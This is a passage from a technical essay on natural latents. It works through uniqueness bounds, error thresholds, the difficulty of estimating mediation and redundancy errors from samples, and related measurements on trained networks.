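A mediator must contain whatever is relevant to more than one data point, and a redundant latent can contain only what all of them share. A short program can therefore compute Λ' from Λ. Its length depends on the errors in the two conditions and on terms that grow with the logarithm of the complexities involved. The proof follows the same diagrams as the one for deterministic latents, but here the diagrams describe how complexities add up. *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov* traces this reading to an approximate form of the algorithmic Markov condition, which is the counterpart of a Bayes net for individual strings.

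Alice and Bob no longer need the same probabilities, but they need the same data and the same Turing machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs. If their machines differ, the error terms include the length of a program that simulates one on the other. They may also use background knowledge, provided each expects the other to have it.

This handles the million-bit channel much better. If the two strings match, any description close to the shortest must store the shared string only once, so both agents' latents contain it. Bob's belief that copying is unlikely corresponds to a machine on which the instruction to copy takes about 50 extra bits. That adds a small multiple of 50 bits to the bound, which is negligible compared with a million.

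Another reader objected that this hardly gets around the problem, since both agents still have to observe exactly the same data points. The objection is fair when the agents disagree about what happened. If Bob's record of a million-bit string differed from Alice's in a random 1% of places, correcting it would take about 81,000 bits. The Solomonoff version allows the agents to have different expectations about shared data, as in the tiny-mixtures example, but handling different data takes additional bits.

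It is also harder to apply. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the logarithmic terms and the extra program length needed to simulate another machine can make the result uninformative for short strings. A reviewer of the post found no rigorous example of a natural latent in this setting and suggested a candidate, in which a fixed, complex program generates each data point from a long random input. The reviewer expected the program to be a natural latent over its outputs with high probability, but did not prove it.

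## Whether the bounds say anything about real models

Applying any of these theorems to a trained network requires numerical values for its mediation and redundancy errors. No published work appears to report these values in bits. We can still work out how small the errors would have to be for the bounds to be informative, and which of them we could measure.

### How small the errors must be

The uniqueness bound is vacuous once ε_med + 2ε_red reaches H(Λ'), the entropy of the latent that Alice wants to recover. For a concept with a fixed list of values, we can restate this limit as an accuracy. Suppose the concept has k equally likely values, and a classifier that sees only one observable picks the wrong value with probability e. Whatever pattern its mistakes follow, the redundancy error for that observable is at most

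h(e) + e · log2(k − 1)

where h(e) is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the bound is informative as long as the classifiers for both observables stay below these error rates:

| Values of the concept | Entropy in bits | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 40% |

Classifiers can therefore be much worse for a detailed concept than for a yes-or-no concept before the bound becomes vacuous. Any mediation error in Bob's latent reduces how much classifier error is allowed. If the mediation error reaches 1 bit, the bound for a yes-or-no concept is vacuous even with perfect classifiers.

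Lorell's theorem, which replaces a noisy latent with a deterministic one, must pass a stricter test. The best choice among a constant, a copy of X1 and a copy of X2 always has a total error equal to the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). If S is the noisy latent's total error, the theorem's bound is informative only if C times S is below that minimum. The next table gives the largest S that meets this condition.

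| Smallest of the three quantities | C = 1771 | C = 96 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00056 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| 3.88 (Carol's two batches) | 0.0022 | 0.040 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 1.0 | 50 |

(All errors are in bits. The value 96 is the lowest that a contributor has reported proving, and no proof supports a value of 2.)

For the bias of Carol's coin, where the total error is about 1.0 bit, a constant of 2 would be small enough for the theorem to be informative. Longer batches hardly help when the constant is large, because doubling their length adds only half a bit to the information they share. For the theorem to be informative, each batch would need about 75 flips with C = 2 and about 10⁵⁸ with C = 96.

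The last row looks more promising for images or text, where two parts of the data may share hundreds of bits, although sharing more bits isn't enough by itself. If the data consist of many independent copies of a small system, the latent's total error grows in proportion to the shared information, and the test gives the same result as for a single copy.

No value of C can make the theorem informative for observables whose best deterministic latent is a trivial one (a copy or a constant), because C·S can't be smaller than that latent's error. Gillen and Harwood found that with small observables the best deterministic latent is often hardly better than a trivial one, although the gap is wider when some values are much more common than others.

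A user who also wants Bob's noisy latent to reveal something about the deterministic latent Γ needs a smaller error still. Bob's latent leaves at most (C + 1)·S bits of Γ unknown, and Γ has at least I(X1;X2) − C·S bits of entropy, since it has to account for the rest of the shared information. The first quantity is certain to be smaller than the second only if

S < I(X1;X2) / (2C + 1)

With 1 bit of shared information and C = 96, the limit is 0.0052 bits, about half the figure in the table.

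### Who needs the large constant

Most users don't need C, which matters only to someone who has a noisy latent and insists on a deterministic one. If a user has two latents, they can measure how well each predicts the other without any theorem. A user who has one latent and wants a guarantee about another person's unknown latent needs the uniqueness theorem, but its bound counts each error once and does not involve C.

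Even that person can often avoid it by rounding the noisy latent sensibly and measuring the result. For Carol's coin, her ten bands give a factor of about 1.4, which replaces C. The theorem is more useful to someone whose first few roundings have failed, because it shows whether a better one must exist.

### Estimating the errors from samples

All these tests need upper bounds on the errors, and the errors differ greatly in how easily data can supply one.

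Redundancy is the easier condition to test when the latent has a modest number of values. One can test it by training a classifier to predict Λ from X1 and measuring its average loss on fresh data, where the loss is −log2 of the probability the classifier gave to the correct value. The expected loss is at least H(Λ|X1) for any classifier, so a poor classifier makes the latent look less redundant than it is, and only sampling error can make it look more redundant.

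The corresponding calculation fails for mediation. The error I(X1;X2|Λ) equals H(X1|Λ) − H(X1|X2,Λ). A predictive model gives an upper bound on the first entropy, but bounding the error from above also requires a lower bound on the second. We would have to know that no model given both X2 and Λ could predict X1 much better than ours does from Λ alone.

Samples alone can't establish a small upper bound on the information that two variables share when the data is rich. Suppose X1 and X2 are each a random string of 60 bits. They could be independent, or a secret shuffling of all the possible strings could turn X1 into X2, in which case they share 60 bits. In a million samples, the chance that any string appears twice is less than one in a million, and without a repeat the samples can't distinguish the two cases. A method that guarantees an upper bound for every distribution must therefore almost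 always return the vacuous bound of 60 bits here. Recordings of a network's activations usually contain far more than 60 bits.

Sorting the data into coarse types makes counting possible, but counting has a bias. Suppose each observable has 100 types and the latent has ten values. If the latent mediates exactly, the error that we calculate from the frequencies in N samples should be zero, but its average is about

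10 · 99 · 99 / (2N · ln 2) ≈ 70,700 / N bits

With a million samples, bias adds 0.07 bits to the estimate. Reducing that to 0.01 bits, the limit for 1 bit of shared information with C = 96, takes about 7 million samples, and reaching the limit for C = 1771 takes about 125 million. Analysts can subtract the expected bias, but the formula for it is reliable only when most combinations of types occur several times.

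Without sorting, the same method gives meaningless results. Suppose we cut each of 50,000 different images in half and treat the halves as observables. Every half occurs once, so counting gives an estimated redundancy error of zero for any latent. If the latent is a label with ten equally common values, the estimated mediation error is log2 5,000, or 12.3 bits, regardless of the true value. A serial number for each image would have zero estimated error on all three conditions, so it would appear to be a perfect natural latent.

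It is much easier to find out which of several latents is best. For any function Γ of the observables, the chain rule gives the total error as

T(Γ) = I(X1;X2) − H(Γ) + 2·[H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2)]

The term that is hard to estimate, I(X1;X2), is the same for every Γ, and classifiers can bound the other terms. Γ does better than a constant exactly when its entropy is more than twice the sum of its redundancy errors. Carol's ten bands pass this test, with 3.32 bits of entropy against 0.88.

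The post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes a similar search, for a latent with low entropy that shares as much information as possible with each observable, and argues that this is probably easier to compute than the two conditions. The formula for T(Γ) supplies the exact trade-off for two observables. Minimising the total error is the same as maximising

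I(Γ;X1) + I(Γ;X2) − 1.5·H(Γ)

### When the network supplies the probabilities

The obstacle to measuring mediation disappears for one distribution, the network's own. A language model gives an exact probability for any continuation of a text, so nobody has to estimate P[X2|X1] for two consecutive passages that the model itself has written. Suppose Λ is some function of the first passage, such as a topic label, and let q be any model that predicts the second passage from Λ alone. Then

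I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ E[log2 P[X2|X1] − log2 q[X2|Λ]]

The right-hand side is the extra loss from seeing the label instead of the passage. It exceeds the mediation error by the divergence between q and the best predictor from Λ, so it is an upper bound on that error for any q.

The inequality also shows how demanding mediation is. Suppose the second passage has 500 tokens (words or word fragments), and the model's loss is 0.01 bits per token higher when it predicts them from the label instead of the full first passage. The upper bound on the mediation error is then 5 bits. Certifying an error of at most 0.1 bits would require a gap of at most 0.0002 bits per token. A topic label is unlikely to achieve a gap that small, because consecutive passages also share names, dates and style.

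But the theorem doesn't require Alice's own concept to mediate, and some networks contain an exact mediator by construction. A recurrent network compresses the first passage into a fixed-size state and generates the second passage from that state alone, so in text the network writes, the two passages are independent given the state.

Suppose Alice's concept is whether such a text is in English or French, and a classifier that sees either passage alone is wrong once in 1,000 cases. Each redundancy error is then at most 0.0114 bits. By the uniqueness theorem with separate errors, the state leaves at most 0.023 bits of the concept unknown, so the best guess from the state is wrong at most 1.1% of the time. This guarantee holds for every network of this kind, and no one has to look inside the network to establish it. But the best guess may take an enormous amount of computation, so a researcher's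 simple probe might fail to find the concept.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel will often represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest mediator. The bounds support the claim that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, but not the prediction that training will find it.

A reader of the forum version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper suggested a use for the one-way guarantee. If an AI system's latent mediates between some future observables, and a human concept is redundant over them, the system could gather information about those observables. People could then, in principle, read the concept off the system's latent without seeing the observables. The main difficulty, the reader added, is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. A concept of such a thing has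 large redundancy errors, which no mediator can compensate for.

### Choosing the observables

The same latent can have very different errors over different observables. Wentworth and Lorell describe a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, in which one part of the state rarely changes and the rest soon stops depending on where it started. The slow part should be a natural latent between the initial state and the state some time later.

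For example, suppose the state consists of two fair bits. At each step, the slow bit flips with probability 1 in 100,000 and the fast bit with probability 1 in 10. The observables are the initial state and the state after some number of steps, and the latent is the initial value of the slow bit.

| Steps between the observables | Mediation error | Redundancy error given the later state | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
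| 1 | 0.53 | 0.0002 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.0015 | 0.0098 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0027 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(All values are in bits. The redundancy error given the initial state is zero.)

After a single step, the fast bit still links the two states, and the latent doesn't explain that link. After 100,000 steps, the slow bit has become unpredictable. Moving the observables from one to 20 steps apart reduces the sum by a factor of almost 190, twice as much as reducing C from 96 to 1 would.

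Images allow a similar choice. Two halves that touch share edges and textures along the cut, and discarding a strip between them removes some of that dependence. Discarding data can't raise the mediation error or lower the redundancy errors. The theorem allows discarding data because Alice and Bob need to agree only on the observables they choose, which may be a small part of what each predicts. But they must choose the observables before comparing latents, since a different pair may have a different natural latent.

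### Measurements on trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell cite indirect evidence that real systems share concepts. Children learn words from a few examples, neural networks contain features that people can interpret, and engineers have grafted parts of networks together and merged separate models. None of this evidence includes a value for the mediation or redundancy error.

Researchers have come closer to measuring redundancy, usually with neurons as the observables. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues found that any large enough random subset of a layer's neurons can largely replace the whole layer. This resembles the advice to chunk observables, since a random half of the neurons may reveal a concept that no single neuron does.

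*Shannon observables* (2025) uses information theory to study a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Over training, information about which digit the image shows becomes more redundant across neurons and depends less on particular ones. After training, the two deeper layers of equal size have more redundancy than the first. In an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, redundancy is higher when the compressed layer is wider. If single neurons are used as observables, the errors therefore probably depend on the width of the network as well as on the concept.

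These results concern only redundancy, one of the two conditions for a natural latent. The other is mediation. If a digit's identity could be recovered from every group of neurons, but the groups also shared information about the slant and thickness of the strokes, the label would have small redundancy errors and a large mediation error.

Informal tests reported on the forums are further from the definitions. One researcher tried a heuristic version of the theory on a digit classifier and found that a few misclassified or barely correct images dominated every effect. A second experiment, which translated interpretable features between simple generative networks, worked much better, but it used an approximation and did not report errors in bits. Another proposal is to train a network to output a latent, using the dependence that remains between the inputs given that latent as the loss, and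 then check whether different networks find the same one. The estimation problem would affect that loss too.

A neighbouring field has carried out the kind of test that natural latents lack. In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied an encoder that learns to give similar representations to related views of a scene while keeping the overall distribution of representations Gaussian. They prove that if the world's true latents are Gaussian and both objectives are fully met, the representation equals the true latents up to a rotation or reflection. For imperfect training, the mean squared error of the recovered latents is at most

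D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two views, δ is how far the similarity loss is above its minimum, and ε measures how far the representation's covariance is from its target.

Klindt and colleagues generated the data, so they knew the true latents and could calculate both sides of the inequality for each trained encoder. The bound held for almost all the encoders. Two with errors near zero exceeded it slightly, which the researchers attribute to noise in estimating ε and δ from finite samples.

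The bound multiplies δ by a large factor when the views are very similar, about 51 when ρ = 0.99, but this can be harmless if training makes δ very small. With two latents and ε = 0, the bound becomes vacuous when it reaches a squared error of 4, because even a useless representation can achieve that error after some rotation or reflection. The bound reaches 4 when δ is about 0.031. The lowest possible loss is 0.04, so the loss can be about three quarters above its minimum before the guarantee disappears.

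Failed assumptions worsened the results more in their experiments, which trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the theorem's Gaussian process, a linear fit explained up to 95% of the variance between representation and latents. When the angles came from a goal-directed robot controller, the fit never explained more than 50% overall.

These errors are squared distances, so nobody can convert them into mediation and redundancy errors. But the same design would also work for testing the bound. A researcher could simulate data with a known natural latent, train several networks on it, and compare the measured H(Λ'|Λ) with the bound.

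### Does the looseness matter?

Lorell accepts the gap between the proved constant and the numerical one for now, because his experiments suggest that the true value is close to 2. If he is right, someone who finds a noisy latent with a small total error can expect a deterministic one with about twice that error. The evidence comes mostly from searches over very small systems, and such searches had also seemed to support the bound for the resampling step before it failed. Lorell's proof rules out an unlimited factor here, but nothing known rules out a worst case of 20 or 50 in larger systems.

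Lorell has another complaint about the large constant, and wants a smaller one mainly because nobody learns anything from the large one's proof. Another reader has promised to spend as long as it takes to understand a proof that reaches a small constant. The uniqueness theorem supports their view, since its constants are the best possible and its proof is short. But a loose bound can also rely on an exact result, as the bound of 698 relies on maximal correlation and its threshold of one half.

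Others think the constant is the wrong thing to worry about. One contributor who worked on the bound said the problem wasn't particularly important compared with much else in the wider research programme. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell had called the same theorem their bottleneck and expected to build nearly all their later work on it. The two views are compatible if the theorem's main value was that it let researchers stop studying stochastic latents. Any finite constant justifies doing so in principle, but errors of a realistic size require a small one.

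The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is much harder to satisfy with real models. Suppose Alice and Bob use two language models, and on text that Alice's model writes, Bob's model has a loss 0.01 bits per token higher than hers. Over two passages totaling 1,000 tokens, D(P‖Q) is 10 bits. Even if Bob's latent mediates exactly under his own model, the bound on H(Λ'|Λ) includes all 10 bits, so it is vacuous for any concept with fewer than about 1,000 values. Reducing the constant C to 2 would not help, because C does not appear in this calculation.

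Alice and Bob could reduce the divergence by agreeing on coarser observables, such as a short summary of each passage, because coarsening never increases a KL divergence. Each summary would still have to contain enough to reveal the concept.
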